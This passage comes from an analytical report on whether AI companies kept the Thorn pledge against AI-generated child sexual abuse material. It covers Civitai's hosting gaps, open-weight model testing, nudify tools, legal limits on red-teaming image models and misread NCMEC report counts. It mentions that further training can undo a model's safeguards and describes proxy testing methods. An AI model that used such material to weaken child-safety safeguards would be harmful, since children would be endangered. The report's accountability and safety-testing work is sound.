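| Measure | July 2024 | October 2024 | January 2025 | April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scan what models on its own servers produce | Missing | Missing | In place | In place |
| Search the collection for copies of known abuse models | Missing | Missing | In place | In place |
| Ban all nudify tools | Missing | Missing | In place | In place |
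| Assess new models before hosting them | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Assess all the models already on the site | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Fix or remove downloadable models known to be capable of producing AIG-CSAM | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Match uploads against verified CSAM lists | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Put child safety information on model pages | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
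| Show warnings in the site's search | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

All three improvements came between October and January. Civitai had nothing new to report in October and told Portnoff that other work had taken priority. Between January and April it closed none of the remaining gaps, although its removals and bans kept rising. Removals could rise without any progress on prevention because Civitai mostly removed models after users had complained about them.

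Civitai also made it difficult to report models. A user who reports a model has to show that it produced the offending content. This is a sensible protection against false complaints for most kinds of rule-breaking, but it is a serious obstacle for AIG-CSAM because a law-abiding user should not have such an image to show. Users had still filed 13,156 reports about models by April 2025. Civitai does not say how many of these were duplicates or mistakes, so it is unclear whether the 282 removals were a good response.

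### Civitai's reasons

Civitai's main reason for not assessing models was that no automated method existed. It had considered running each new model on isolated machines with a fixed set of prompts and scanning the results, but lacked the hardware to do this for every upload. In July 2024 it told Portnoff that it hoped to have a trial version "later this year". In its report for the year to April 2025, it again expected one "later this year", meaning 2025.

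This reason is partly convincing. Civitai receives far more models than any developer makes, and testing for AIG-CSAM can be illegal. Stability AI avoids the legal problem by testing whether its models produce adult nudity, as a sign of what else they might produce. That test would be less useful to Civitai, because many of its models are openly meant for adult content and would fail it. But Civitai could have begun with the most downloaded models instead of waiting until it could test all of them.

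A lack of testing technology also does not explain why Civitai left alone the models it already knew about. Thorn's first report identified an older family of image models on the site that researchers had confirmed could produce AIG-CSAM. Civitai was working on a fix, a small add-on that suppresses a chosen concept. It used this fix on its own servers, but by April 2025 had extended it to only "a single series of models". Civitai already makes some models available only on its servers, where its filters apply. It could have done the same with the whole older family until the fix was ready, though this would have annoyed many lawful users.

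Civitai said it could not match uploads against NCMEC's hash list until it had a licence for PhotoDNA, Microsoft's image-matching software. It was seeking the licence in July 2024 and was still seeking it in April 2025. Microsoft signed the same pledge, so one of the two companies should explain the delay. Civitai could also have checked uploads without the licence, as Stability AI does with a list that Thorn maintains.

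The missing check matters because Civitai lets users train their own models on its site. By April 2025 it had found 74 instances of CSAM in images users uploaded for training and reported them all to NCMEC. Civitai says it reviews every training dataset with classifiers, metadata and human moderators. These reviews are a real safeguard, but matching images against a verified list might have caught known CSAM that the classifiers missed. Thorn's "not applicable" label for Civitai on the training-data promise is also generous, because the site lets others train models.

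Civitai worried that a public section for safety information on each model page would point offenders to the models without safeguards. Portnoff had already suggested a way around this. Civitai could ask uploaders how they cleaned their data and use the answers to decide whether to host the model, without having to publish them. Civitai said it was exploring the idea, but was also concerned about creating "friction for compliant users".

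The verdicts on Civitai, as of April 2025, are:

- **Hosting: partly kept.** Civitai has clear rules and removes models that break them. But it promised to minimise the hosting of models that generate AIG-CSAM, and it knowingly left some available for download without a fix.
- **Harmful tools: partly kept.** It banned nudify tools and removed 19, but Portnoff and Simpson found that it had no process for detecting them consistently. Moderators searched titles and descriptions from time to time.
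- **Safety information: not kept.** Civitai promised only to "endeavor" to provide it, but a year of considering formats is very little effort for a few questions on an upload form.

### What researchers found on the site

Two academic studies provide outside evidence of how well Civitai enforces its rules. Both are about deepfakes, mostly of adult women, which the Thorn pledge does not cover, so neither can show that Civitai broke the pledge.

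Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce photorealistic minors, and concluded that Civitai seemed to enforce this ban well. This is the best outside evidence in Civitai's favour, but they judged models by their names, descriptions and tags, and for ethical reasons generated no pictures. Their result therefore covers models that people openly present as depicting children, and does not show what the other models on the site can do.

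Users uploaded almost 2,400 new models of real adults in December 2024 alone, eight months after Civitai signed the pledge. Of 2,083 deepfake models examined more closely, nearly all of them from Civitai, 96 per cent depicted women. Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people at the time, but not models that could make them. Many of the models' descriptions hinted at sexual use, and Hawkins and colleagues found no sign that the people depicted had agreed.

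The contrast suggests that Civitai could control what it hosted when it had a clear rule and wanted to enforce it. The work might not have been spread across many users, since one user had uploaded 975 of the models.

Ghosh and colleagues studied Civitai's "bounties", in which a user offers payment for a model or picture. They collected 4,847 requests from October 2023 to January 2025 and identified 323 for deepfakes of real people, 289 of them women. Only 24 requests openly asked for sexual content.

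In August 2024 Civitai banned requests for depictions of real people. The ban may have reduced the number of such requests, but Ghosh and colleagues report that they persisted, and that some were still on the site when they wrote their paper, published in January 2026. Civitai's warning that only non-sexual pictures of the person are allowed was also missing from 10 of the 24 sexual requests.

Thorn's January report counted Civitai's ban on nudify tools as progress on the pledge, but the bounty study shows that a new rule on this site can go unenforced for a long time, and the same could happen with this ban.

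### Whether the pledge or the payment companies moved Civitai

Businesses that Civitai depends on were putting pressure on it before it signed the pledge. In December 2023 its cloud provider OctoML stopped working with it, days after 404 Media reported that people were using the site to make images that "could be categorized as child pornography". Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* reports that OctoML had at first planned to stay and add safeguards. Civitai signed the pledge four months after OctoML left.

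Civitai made its biggest rule changes in spring 2025, under pressure from payment companies. It banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped users earning money from depictions of real people and made those depictions harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It still lost its card processor and had to suspend card payments from 23 May, as 404 Media reported in *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month it also banned all models of real people, citing payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

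The pledge does not explain this ban well. It covers children, and Civitai had hosted models of real adults for a year after signing without breaking it. *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (404 Media, 2025) reports that Tensor.Art, a similar site that never signed the pledge, restricted sexual content and models of celebrities in July 2025, again because of payment companies. Commercial pressure was evidently enough to bring about these restrictions without a pledge.

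The pledge more plausibly explains the three improvements Civitai made by January 2025. Thorn had listed each as missing in July 2024, and Civitai then did what Thorn had asked. Civitai might have done some of this anyway, given its experience with OctoML. Pressure from payment companies seems a less likely cause, because Civitai's payment trouble became public months later and the companies' known demands concerned what content the site allowed. There is no sign that they asked for hash matching or for tests of models before hosting.

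So the pledge probably produced some modest technical changes, while payment companies and new laws produced a much larger change in a few weeks. Thorn could publish a list of gaps, but it lacked their leverage, such as a payment company's ability to cut off Civitai's income.

This doesn't justify putting payment companies in charge of child safety, because they can act without publishing a standard and they also push out lawful work. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* makes this complaint about their pressure on games sites, though it accepts that some of the models on Civitai caused real harm.

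The ban also had limited reach. Users had downloaded the banned models and re-uploaded over 5,000 of them to Hugging Face in an organised effort to preserve them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Removing a model is more effective if other hosts block it too. Thorn maintains a shared list of hashes for models built to produce AIG-CSAM, and Invoke uses it to block uploads. Civitai told Thorn only about its own list. If Civitai doesn't already send its confirmed cases to the shared list, it should, so that other hosts can block 258 more models.

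### Models that are already released

Developers of open-weight models have less control than Civitai because they cannot recall downloaded copies, so their best chance to prevent abuse is before release.

Stability AI reported that it tested all its models in the year to April 2025 and found no problems related to CSAM or CSEM. It also said that a British police unit had tested Stable Diffusion 3 before release and could not get it to generate CSAM. A police test is better evidence than a company's own test, but the public has only Stability AI's account of it. Stability AI also says that it retrains models when tests reveal a harmful capability, so it is unclear whether it counted problems before or after retraining. Until the police unit or another tester publishes results, the verdict on this testing is "cannot be told".

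Even a truthfully reported zero describes a model only as it was released, and other people can then change the model by training it further. Hawkins and colleagues looked at 10,991 adapted versions of Stable Diffusion on Civitai and Hugging Face, after excluding the least used ones. A developer of open models should therefore also test how easily further training undoes the model's safeguards, but Stability AI does not mention doing this.

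Most of the other protections Stability AI describes apply only to its online service. It filters prompts there, compares uploads with known CSAM and attaches C2PA records to the results. It admits that its open models don't attach these records. The 13 reports it sent to NCMEC in the year give the public no information about people who run its models on their own computers.

Mistral AI has the same difficulty with its open models. It told Thorn that it releases new models in phases, typically starting with 5 per cent of users and watching for problems. This is a good precaution on its own servers, but it cannot work for an open release, because everyone can download the model at once and the company cannot watch how they use it. Mistral AI relies on users to report abuse of its open models.

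Mistral AI said it had assessed all its new models for CSEM before hosting them, but it had not gone back to older models that it had never assessed. It also had not confirmed what its image supplier, Black Forest Labs, does to prevent abuse. Mistral AI said it was waiting for the final details of the EU's AI Act. That might justify delaying a formal testing procedure, but the company could have asked Black Forest Labs about its safeguards without waiting for the Act. The hosting promise is "partly kept" as of April 2025.

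Both companies could still do something about old models:

- stop offering risky versions themselves, and ask hosting sites to remove or restrict them
- give hosting sites the hashes of those versions, so that the sites can block new uploads
- release safer replacements that are good enough for people to switch

These steps would reduce new downloads, which can stay very high long after a model's release. Hawkins and colleagues noted that the two most popular Stable Diffusion models on Hugging Face together had 5 million downloads a month. Stability AI's report does not mention any of these steps for its earlier models. As a signatory with open models, the company should at least publish a list of the versions it still offers and say which ones it has tested.

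Meta also releases open models. Its licence terms forbid using them to exploit children, and it told Thorn that it tests models and tries to fix the problems it finds. The terms give Meta grounds to act against someone it catches breaking them, but it cannot see what people do with downloaded copies.

### Safety information for other developers

The promised child safety section in a model's documentation matters most when other people build on the model.

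| Company | What it told Thorn about its documentation |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Added a child safety section during the year |
| Metaphysic | A card with child safety information for every model and dataset |
| Google | Model cards and technical reports; no child safety section mentioned |
| Meta | A guide to building responsibly with its Llama models; no child safety section mentioned |
| Mistral AI | No child safety section yet; waiting for details of the AI Act |

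Metaphysic and Anthropic, the two companies that reported having a child safety section, are the ones whose documentation matters least for this purpose. Nobody outside Metaphysic can use its models, and Anthropic releases no open models and had none that made images. Mistral AI and Meta release models for others to modify, and the developers who do so need the information much more.

Mistral AI's admission is enough to mark this part of its promise "not kept" as of April 2025. Google and Meta may have included the information without telling Thorn, so a checker should read their model cards before giving a verdict.

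### Nudify tools in adverts, app stores and search

Signatories promised to remove services used to "nudify" children from their platforms and search results. Few such services would openly advertise that purpose. But Portnoff argued in July 2024 that the technology can be used on children however it is marketed, so a company has to remove nudify services in general to keep this promise.

Meta bans adverts for nudify apps, even those without nudity. It told Portnoff and Simpson that it reviews adverts mainly with automated tools before they run, and that the review may include the page an advert links to. It had also begun sharing information about nudify apps with other companies through Lantern, an industry programme for exchanging warnings about abusive accounts. Meta called the work challenging because it has millions of advertisers and the ones it blocks try to return.

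In June 2025 Meta also sued the company behind a group of nudify apps, alleging that it had kept placing adverts after Meta repeatedly removed them. The lawsuit is evidence that Meta was willing to spend money on enforcement. By suing, Meta also in effect admitted that its review had kept approving the adverts, because they could not have appeared otherwise.

Meta did not tell Thorn how many nudify adverts it had rejected before they ran, or how many it had removed afterwards. The number removed afterwards is more important, because an advert can bring a service thousands of customers in a day. Outsiders can count the nudify adverts they find in Meta's public advert library, but they will miss those with vague wording, so their count is a minimum. Such counts would be much more useful if Meta published how many people saw each advert before Meta removed it.

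The verdict for Meta is "partly kept" under the common text of the pledge. Meta's own narrower version might not cover adverts on Facebook and Instagram. But Meta answered Thorn's question about this promise by describing its advert rules, and it said Facebook and Instagram offer search. It would be odd for Meta to take credit for these measures under the promise and then deny that the promise covers them.

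Google's answer about search mostly covered harmful content. It removes pages with CSAM from its results, lowers the ranking of sites that have a lot of it, and has made it easier for victims of sexual deepfakes to get pages with those deepfakes removed. These measures help people whose pictures are already online, but they do not necessarily stop someone from finding a nudify service, because the service's own website may contain no illegal images. Google did not tell Thorn whether it removes such websites from its results.

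OpenAI said it had investigated nudify sites and used lists of allowed and blocked sites to keep them out of ChatGPT's search. It also blocks web addresses where the IWF has confirmed abuse images. Microsoft runs the search engine Bing, but gave Thorn only a link to its own report. Mistral AI relies on Brave for search and said that Brave scans for CSAM, but did not mention nudify services.

Google pointed to app store rules that prohibit AI-generated sexual deepfakes and content that exploits children. It did not say how many apps it had rejected or removed, and the rules alone do not show whether nudify apps get through. An outsider can check by looking for apps whose store pages offer to undress people in photographs, reporting them, and recording how long Google takes to act. The checker should not upload anyone's picture to test an app, and does not need to, because the app's description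 is enough to show that it breaks the rules.

The verdict on this promise is "cannot be told" for both Google and OpenAI. OpenAI described a measure that fits the promise better, but neither company published results. Both could report how many nudify services they had blocked and how many of those they found before receiving a complaint.

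## Find out who verified the claims

In the annual report, Portnoff and Simpson state that Thorn "has not independently confirmed, investigated or audited" the companies' survey answers or the transparency reports they linked to. They don't guarantee that the data is accurate or complete, and they say it remains the property of the company that supplied it. Anyone who wants the evidence behind a figure will therefore probably have to ask that company.

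This disclaimer is easy to miss in Thorn's publicity. In its summary of the year, Thorn calls the blocked prompts and removed models "real wins" and concludes that Safety by Design, done rigorously, "is effective". It mentions only in a closing note that it did not verify the data. The conclusion would be too strong even if every figure were correct, because the number of blocked prompts does not show how many got through.

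### Thorn's several roles

Thorn brought the companies together, wrote the principles with All Tech Is Human, and collects the progress reports. It also sells products and advice to AI companies. Thorn's brochure *Protect your AI model from misuse* (2025) offers red teaming, help with writing policies, and software for detecting abuse material. One reason it gives for hiring Thorn is that Thorn's team convened the companies behind the Safety by Design principles. The brochure's checklist of recommended measures marks the ones for which Thorn sells technology or consulting.

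Some signatories use Thorn's tools. OpenAI uses Thorn's classifier, and Stability AI uses Thorn's detection tool, Safer. Invoke uses Thorn's list of harmful models, and Thorn counted this as part of Invoke's progress.

These roles give Thorn two opposing conflicts of interest. It could gain by finding gaps that its products would fill, such as Invoke's failure to scan uploaded files, but it could also lose a customer by criticising one too harshly. Mistral AI, for example, has the longest list of gaps and had stopped using Thorn's hash-matching service. That is probably a coincidence, since the list is based on omissions that Mistral AI itself described and most companies have no list at all, but an assessor with nothing to sell would avoid the suspicion of bias.

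There are still good reasons to involve Thorn. Few organisations know as much about both child abuse and AI, and the companies might not have answered a less friendly one. Thorn presents the progress reports as only the first part of a three-part strategy. These are meant to create awareness and, where necessary, pressure. The second part is technical standards, which open "the door for third party auditing", and the third is advising policymakers on which legal requirements are feasible.

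This is a reasonable order, because an auditor needs a standard to audit against. But the first part depends on companies disclosing something the public could press them about, and most declined a gap analysis. Thorn accepts that its reports are not enough. It writes in its summary of the year that third-party assessments find "blind spots that internal teams may miss", and its brochure tells developers to allow independent safety audits. The auditor should be someone other than Thorn, because Thorn wrote the principles and would be checking companies that use its tools.

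### Why testing a model can be a crime

The obvious way for an independent auditor to test an image model is to ask it for abuse images and see whether it refuses. This is legally risky in the United States, because if the model doesn't refuse, the auditor may have produced and possessed CSAM.

Federal law has no general exemption for research. It gives a defence to someone who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. That could protect a person who came across an image by accident, but it is little use to a team that plans to run thousands of tests.

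Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, explained that the Constitution also limits prosecutions over computer-generated images. Courts have treated some wholly fictional images differently from pictures of real children. A tester can't safely rely on this, because nobody knows in advance what a model will draw, and a generated face could closely resemble a real child's.

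According to *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AIG-CSAM, some developers respond by testing proxies, which are legal requests that suggest what else the model could do, while others avoid this kind of testing altogether. Thorn limits its tests too. David Rust-Smith, its machine-learning engineer, told Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, that it would do more if there weren't "so much uncertainty around which parts of this are risky". When one of Thorn's detection models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store and review CSAM.

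Under the proxy test Thorn suggests, a model that can draw both a child and a nude adult should be considered capable of combining them. This is a sensible precaution, but it does not show how often a particular product would comply with an abusive request. Developers would also struggle to show that a model is safe by removing one of the two concepts from its training data. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary experiments in which her team filtered out about 94 per cent of the training data for a concept, such as images of children. The model could still draw a child wearing glasses. A developer that had removed most pictures of children might therefore wrongly conclude that its model couldn't produce abuse images, and the law discourages testing that conclusion directly.

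Usage policies also generally prohibit the requests that researchers outside the companies would need to make. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains that breaking a usage policy violates the company's terms of service. A company can solve this by promising not to ban or sue good-faith researchers, but it cannot promise that they won't be prosecuted.

The legal risk doesn't excuse all of the secrecy. In *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, the Tech Coalition, the companies' own industry group, lists transparency as one feature of effective testing, alongside the advice to stay within the law. Google could publish how many of its 700,000 test responses broke its rules, and doing so wouldn't require producing any new images.

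### Proposals for protected testing

Pfefferkorn has proposed several ways for the US government to protect testers, which Mithani sets out:

- **A law.** Congress could pass a narrow exemption for people who test models for CSAM. Pfefferkorn thinks this would do the most good.
- **A letter from the Department of Justice.** The department could publicly say that it will not prosecute such tests. It did something similar for computer security in 2022, when it adopted a policy against charging good-faith researchers under the main federal hacking law.
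- **An executive order.** This would be quicker than a law, but a later president could revoke it, and a later administration could withdraw a Justice Department letter just as easily.

Individual companies could also make private agreements with the department, though Pfefferkorn points out that this would not work on a large scale. State laws help only a little. Arkansas exempts this kind of testing from its possession law, but testers there must still obey the stricter federal law. OpenAI's proposal that states protect good-faith testing would have the same weakness.

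An offender could abuse the exemption by claiming to be a tester, so Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only people whom a company employs or has under contract. That would make abuse much harder, but it would also exclude a university researcher whom no company had invited. Companies would then choose their own examiners, so the exemption would improve safety testing more than independent verification. Congress could reduce this problem by also letting a public body approve independent testers.

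Some people in Congress dislike the idea of an exemption because they think it helps big technology companies that deserve punishment. There is also some doubt about how companies would use it. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a response to an opinion piece by Pfefferkorn in the *New York Times*, complains that the industry has misused the term "red teaming". An exemption could address both objections by requiring testers to record what they tested, report failures to a regulator and publish summary results.

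Testers still had no federal protection when Mithani wrote in September 2025, and *Position* still described direct testing as illegal in July 2026. A related bill on training data would not change this. It would have the US standards agency NIST write a voluntary framework for finding and removing CSAM from that data, and would give developers who follow it limited protection from civil lawsuits. Senator John Cornyn introduced the bill in July 2025, and by June 2026 it had made no further progress, according to Congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025).

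In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to test models (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, 2025). It also said it would convene experts to design safeguards against leaks and to protect the testers' wellbeing.

The bill already contained a power to authorise testing for CSAM. Lord Hanson's *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) explained that the new version would also cover extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and advice on grooming. Including grooming advice matters for the Thorn pledge because grooming text is CSEM, so authorised testers could examine chatbots as well as image generators. Ministers can also change the list of offences that the defence covers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

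The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but that alone did not make testing legal. In May, the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) described the defence as a "delegated power", which means a minister still has to make regulations and authorise particular testers. A separate offence of making or possessing AI tools adapted to create abuse images was still not in force in August, according to the text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). A tester in Britain should therefore check for both the regulations and its own authorisation before starting work.

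The British approach also permits testing without requiring it, so a company could decline to let an authorised charity examine an unreleased model. The charity might also have to keep its results confidential. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners wanted the government to do more. Unless the regulations let testers publish at least whether a model passed, they won't help outsiders check the pledge.

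### Who else looked, and what they could see

While the law on testing remained unsettled, others scrutinised the companies in different ways. The table ranks them from strongest to weakest by how much they can find out and how independent they are.

| Who | What they can obtain | Independence | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Courts | Internal documents and sworn testimony | High | Slow, and much of the evidence stays sealed |
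| Regulators with power to demand answers | Answers to set questions, with fines for refusing | High | The company still writes the answers |
| US senators, by letter | Written answers | High, though politics affects whom they ask | A company can ignore a letter |
| Journalists | Leaks and interviews with insiders | High | Depends on someone talking |
| Academics | Public datasets, models and websites | Usually high | No view inside the company |
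| Thorn | Whatever a company chooses to say | Limited | Nobody checks the answers |

**Courts** can reveal what a company knew. In a lawsuit against Meta, the state of New Mexico cited an internal 2021 estimate that about 100,000 children a day received sexual harassment on Facebook and Instagram. The estimate became public in January 2024, when more of the complaint was unsealed. Meta replied that the state used selective quotes and cherry-picked documents. The case was not about generative AI, but it shows that lawsuits can uncover figures that companies are unlikely to put in a voluntary report. But plaintiffs choose documents that support their case, so a checker should read the company's reply and wait for the court's findings before treating an allegation as fact.

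**Regulators** are more useful for checking a pledge regularly, because they can ask several companies the same questions year after year. Australia's eSafety Commissioner is the best example. A 2021 law lets her require companies to explain how they deal with child abuse material, and lets her seek fines if they don't answer. In July 2024 she ordered Google, Meta, Microsoft and several other companies to report every six months for two years, including on AI-generated abuse material where it was relevant to their services. Google, Meta and Microsoft had signed the Thorn pledge a few months earlier.

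In response to an earlier notice from eSafety, for example, Google disclosed that between April 2023 and February 2024 it had received 86 user reports of suspected AI-generated child abuse material made with its chatbot Gemini. These were only suspicions, and the reports came before Google signed the pledge. Still, user reports usefully supplement a company's own detection figures, because some will concern material that its filters missed.

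Companies can also fail to answer a regulator's questions, but the regulator can report that publicly. In August 2025, eSafety reported that Apple and Google's YouTube had not said how many user reports of child abuse they had received. If a company doesn't answer one of Thorn's questions, the public may never know that Thorn asked it.

The Australian rules can also be enforced after a company changes owners, whereas nobody could force a new owner to honour a promise made to Thorn. The commissioner fined X 610,500 Australian dollars in 2023 for failing to properly answer questions about child abuse material. X argued that it didn't have to answer because she had sent the notice to Twitter, which had since merged into X. The Federal Court rejected this argument.

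**Senate letters** have less force, because a company can refuse to reply unless the committee issues a subpoena. Knowingly giving false answers to a committee's inquiry can still be a crime. Amazon gave a detailed account of its million reports to NCMEC in reply to a letter from Grassley, while its annual entry in Thorn's report was only a link. A senator can also ask follow-up questions about one failure, as Grassley did, whereas a company filling in a yearly survey can move on to the next item. But Grassley wrote to only two of the eleven signatories.

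**Journalists** found some of the most damaging evidence. Bloomberg publicized the problems with Amazon's reports, and Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for chatbots. Neither outlet relied on the company to volunteer the information, and both companies then confirmed important facts. But this kind of reporting can depend on leaks, so a company with many disgruntled employees may look worse than one with equally bad safeguards and more loyal staff.

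**Academics** can only study what is public, but they can choose their own sample and explain how they counted. Thiel could search LAION-5B without asking its makers, and Hawkins and colleagues could count models on Civitai, which had never published such a count. Other researchers can repeat this work, which is rarely possible with a leak or a sealed document.

None of these checks covers all eleven companies or all nine promises. They also tend to cover the biggest companies and catch the most visible failures. A small signatory that quietly stopped filtering its training data would probably escape all of them.

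### Standards that an auditor could use

Two projects might make regular audits possible. One is a draft recommended practice from the IEEE. Thorn led the effort to set up the working group for it, and the IEEE authorised the project on 21 March 2024, a month before the companies announced their pledge.

IEEE does not seem to have approved the draft by July 2026, ten months after the working group voted to send it to ballot. IEEE's *Enabling Trustworthy Digital Experiences for Children* still listed the draft under its project number, P3462, with no year of publication, though several other documents on the list had one. The list may have been out of date, but calling the practice an approved standard would require better evidence.

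Approval by IEEE would not show that a company kept its pledges either. IEEE standards contain mandatory requirements ("shall"), while its recommended practices describe what IEEE prefers ("should"). An auditor can check a company against a list of recommendations, but the company can depart from one and still say that it followed the practice overall. The document will be much more useful if it specifies what records a company should keep and how to measure whether a safeguard works.

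The second project is the December 2025 safety protocol from Thorn and the UK AI Security Institute, which covers every stage of a model from training to hosting and moderation. Thorn is right that technical standards allow third-party audits, but neither its announcement nor the IEEE's description of its own project names anyone who will do them. Someone still has to choose the auditors, pay them and make companies give them access.

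An auditor can check a company's work by repeating a small fraction of it. Suppose an auditor wanted to check how Google graded its 700,000 test responses. If the auditor regraded 3,000 of them at random and found no mistakes, they could be 95 per cent confident that Google had misgraded fewer than about one in 1,000. The auditor should also look at the prompts, because regrading the responses would not show whether Google had asked the right questions.

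### A pledge that came with a test

A voluntary pledge can include outside checks from the start, as the European Union's code of conduct on illegal hate speech did. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to the code with the European Commission in May 2016, promising to review most valid notices of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and remove the content where necessary. Meta, Microsoft and Google, which owns YouTube, had therefore accepted outside monitoring of a voluntary promise eight years before they signed the Thorn pledge.

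The Commission tested this promise in repeated rounds, usually of about six weeks. Charities and some public bodies across Europe looked for posts they considered illegal and reported them to the companies. They sent some reports as ordinary users and others through channels for trusted organisations, so the Commission could see whether companies treated ordinary users worse. The groups recorded how quickly each company responded and whether it removed the post. The Commission then published the results, including figures for individual companies.

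| Results published | Notices | Reviewed within 24 hours | Content removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2016 | 600 | 40% | 28% |
| January 2018 | 2,982 | 82% | 70% |
| June 2020 | 4,364 | 90% | 71% |
| November 2022 | 3,634 | 64% | 64% |

The companies improved a lot in the first few years, probably partly because of the monitoring, though they were also under political pressure. Germany, for example, passed a law in 2017 that threatened large fines for leaving illegal content online. After 2020, the companies responded to notices more slowly. A company writing its own report could have emphasised the rising number of posts it had removed, but it could not hide the slower responses from the Commission.

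The digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now walked out of the Commission's discussions in May 2016, complaining that civil society had been shut out of the negotiations and that the code put companies' own rules ahead of the law. The free-expression group Article 19 warned that companies would remove lawful speech to be safe.

The figures can't show whether this criticism is right, because the groups that sent the notices also decided what was illegal. If a company left a post up, it might have broken its promise or correctly judged the post to be lawful. A company that deleted every reported post would have scored 100 per cent. The Commission cautioned that the results did not measure how common hate speech was. Companies could also have handled notices from well-known organisations with special care, although the groups partly guarded against that by sending some notices as ordinary users.

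In January 2025 the Commission brought a revised code under the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives regulators legal powers over large platforms. Companies now aim to review at least two-thirds of notices from the monitoring groups within 24 hours.

The same method would suit several of the Thorn promises, and people would disagree much less about what is illegal for CSAM than for hate speech. A hotline such as the IWF, whose analysts already assess abuse material, could report what it found on the signatories' platforms and publish how long each company took to remove it. Other groups could report nudify adverts and apps without handling any illegal images. These checks would reveal nothing about training data or unreleased models, but Thorn could arrange them without waiting for a new law.

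## Ask whether the harm fell

Even if an audit confirmed that a company had kept all nine promises, just as many children might be harmed as before. The signatories promised to take certain measures, so a rise in abuse would not by itself mean that they broke their promises. But the measures were meant to protect children, and people checking whether they did usually use one of two counts. NCMEC counts the reports it receives that have some connection to generative AI. The IWF counts the AI-generated images and videos that its analysts have judged illegal.

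### NCMEC's changing total

NCMEC received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)*. The published totals for 2025 seem to conflict. A January 2026 Bloomberg article, reprinted in The Star, gave more than 1 million. In March, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gave 1.5 million. By August, NCMEC's page on generative AI gave "more than 400,000".

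The difference comes from Amazon's scan of its training data, which produced 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports. Subtracting them leaves about 400,000. NCMEC explained this on its page in May, but the August version no longer mentioned Amazon. Removing those reports was sensible, but NCMEC should have kept the explanation, because a reader who saw both versions might think that over a million reports had vanished.

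The remaining reports concern very different things:

| What the report was about | Reports in 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| CSAM that a company found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AIG-CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Users attempting to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, with no text prompt | 145,000+ |
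| Other exploitation, such as through chat | 3,000+ |
| AI involved in some way, but too little information to tell how | 200,000+ |

In March, NCMEC gave 133,000 for the last row, which left the rows about 70,000 short of the total. The new figure closes that gap. So for about half of the 400,000 reports, NCMEC does not know what AI had to do with the case.

Fewer than 2 per cent of the reports clearly concern someone who generated or possessed AIG-CSAM. NCMEC also publishes a broader figure of 182,000, which adds the third and fourth rows and covers offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material. In four-fifths of these reports, a user used AI on a CSAM file without a text prompt. That is serious, but the category does not show how often the tool produced a new image. When Google announced a system that automatically tags AI-generated CSAM, it described all 182,000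 reports as "involving AI-generated content", a broader claim than NCMEC's breakdown supports.

The 2024 figure may have the same problem as the original 2025 figure. According to Pfefferkorn, Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024, and Amazon told Engadget that it set up its channel for these reports that year. If most of them came from training data and carried the AI label, they made up nearly half of the 67,000. NCMEC has removed Amazon from its 2025 total but not from its 2024 total, so the rise between the two years could be steeper than it looks.

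People tend to drop these caveats when they calculate a percentage. In November 2026 the child safety institute Childlight compared the 4,700 reports of 2023 with the 400,000 of 2025 and calculated a rise of more than 8,400 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). The arithmetic is correct, but Childlight itself warned that reporting practices can make the figures look like a surge in AIG-CSAM.

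### How one company's reports became a "flood"

The public had already misread these figures once. In July 2025, the New York Times reported that companies had sent NCMEC 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The article, which The Star also ran as *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025), opened by describing a "new flood" of material created by AI.

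The newspaper corrected the story a day later. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the newspaper explained that the 485,000 reports included attempts to create material as well as finished material. This was still wrong about most of the reports, which came from Amazon and involved neither.

In September 2025, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025) gave its own count for the same six months, 440,419, up from 6,835 a year earlier. It called the increases "alarming" but did not break the number down. NCMEC's count and the Times's must use different definitions, since the Times attributed 455,000 reports to Amazon and OpenAI alone. The press release for a US Senate bill on keeping CSAM out of AI models also cited the Times article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading.

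After Bloomberg reported the source of the material Amazon had found, Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78 per cent of the AI-related reports in that half-year did not involve AIG-CSAM.

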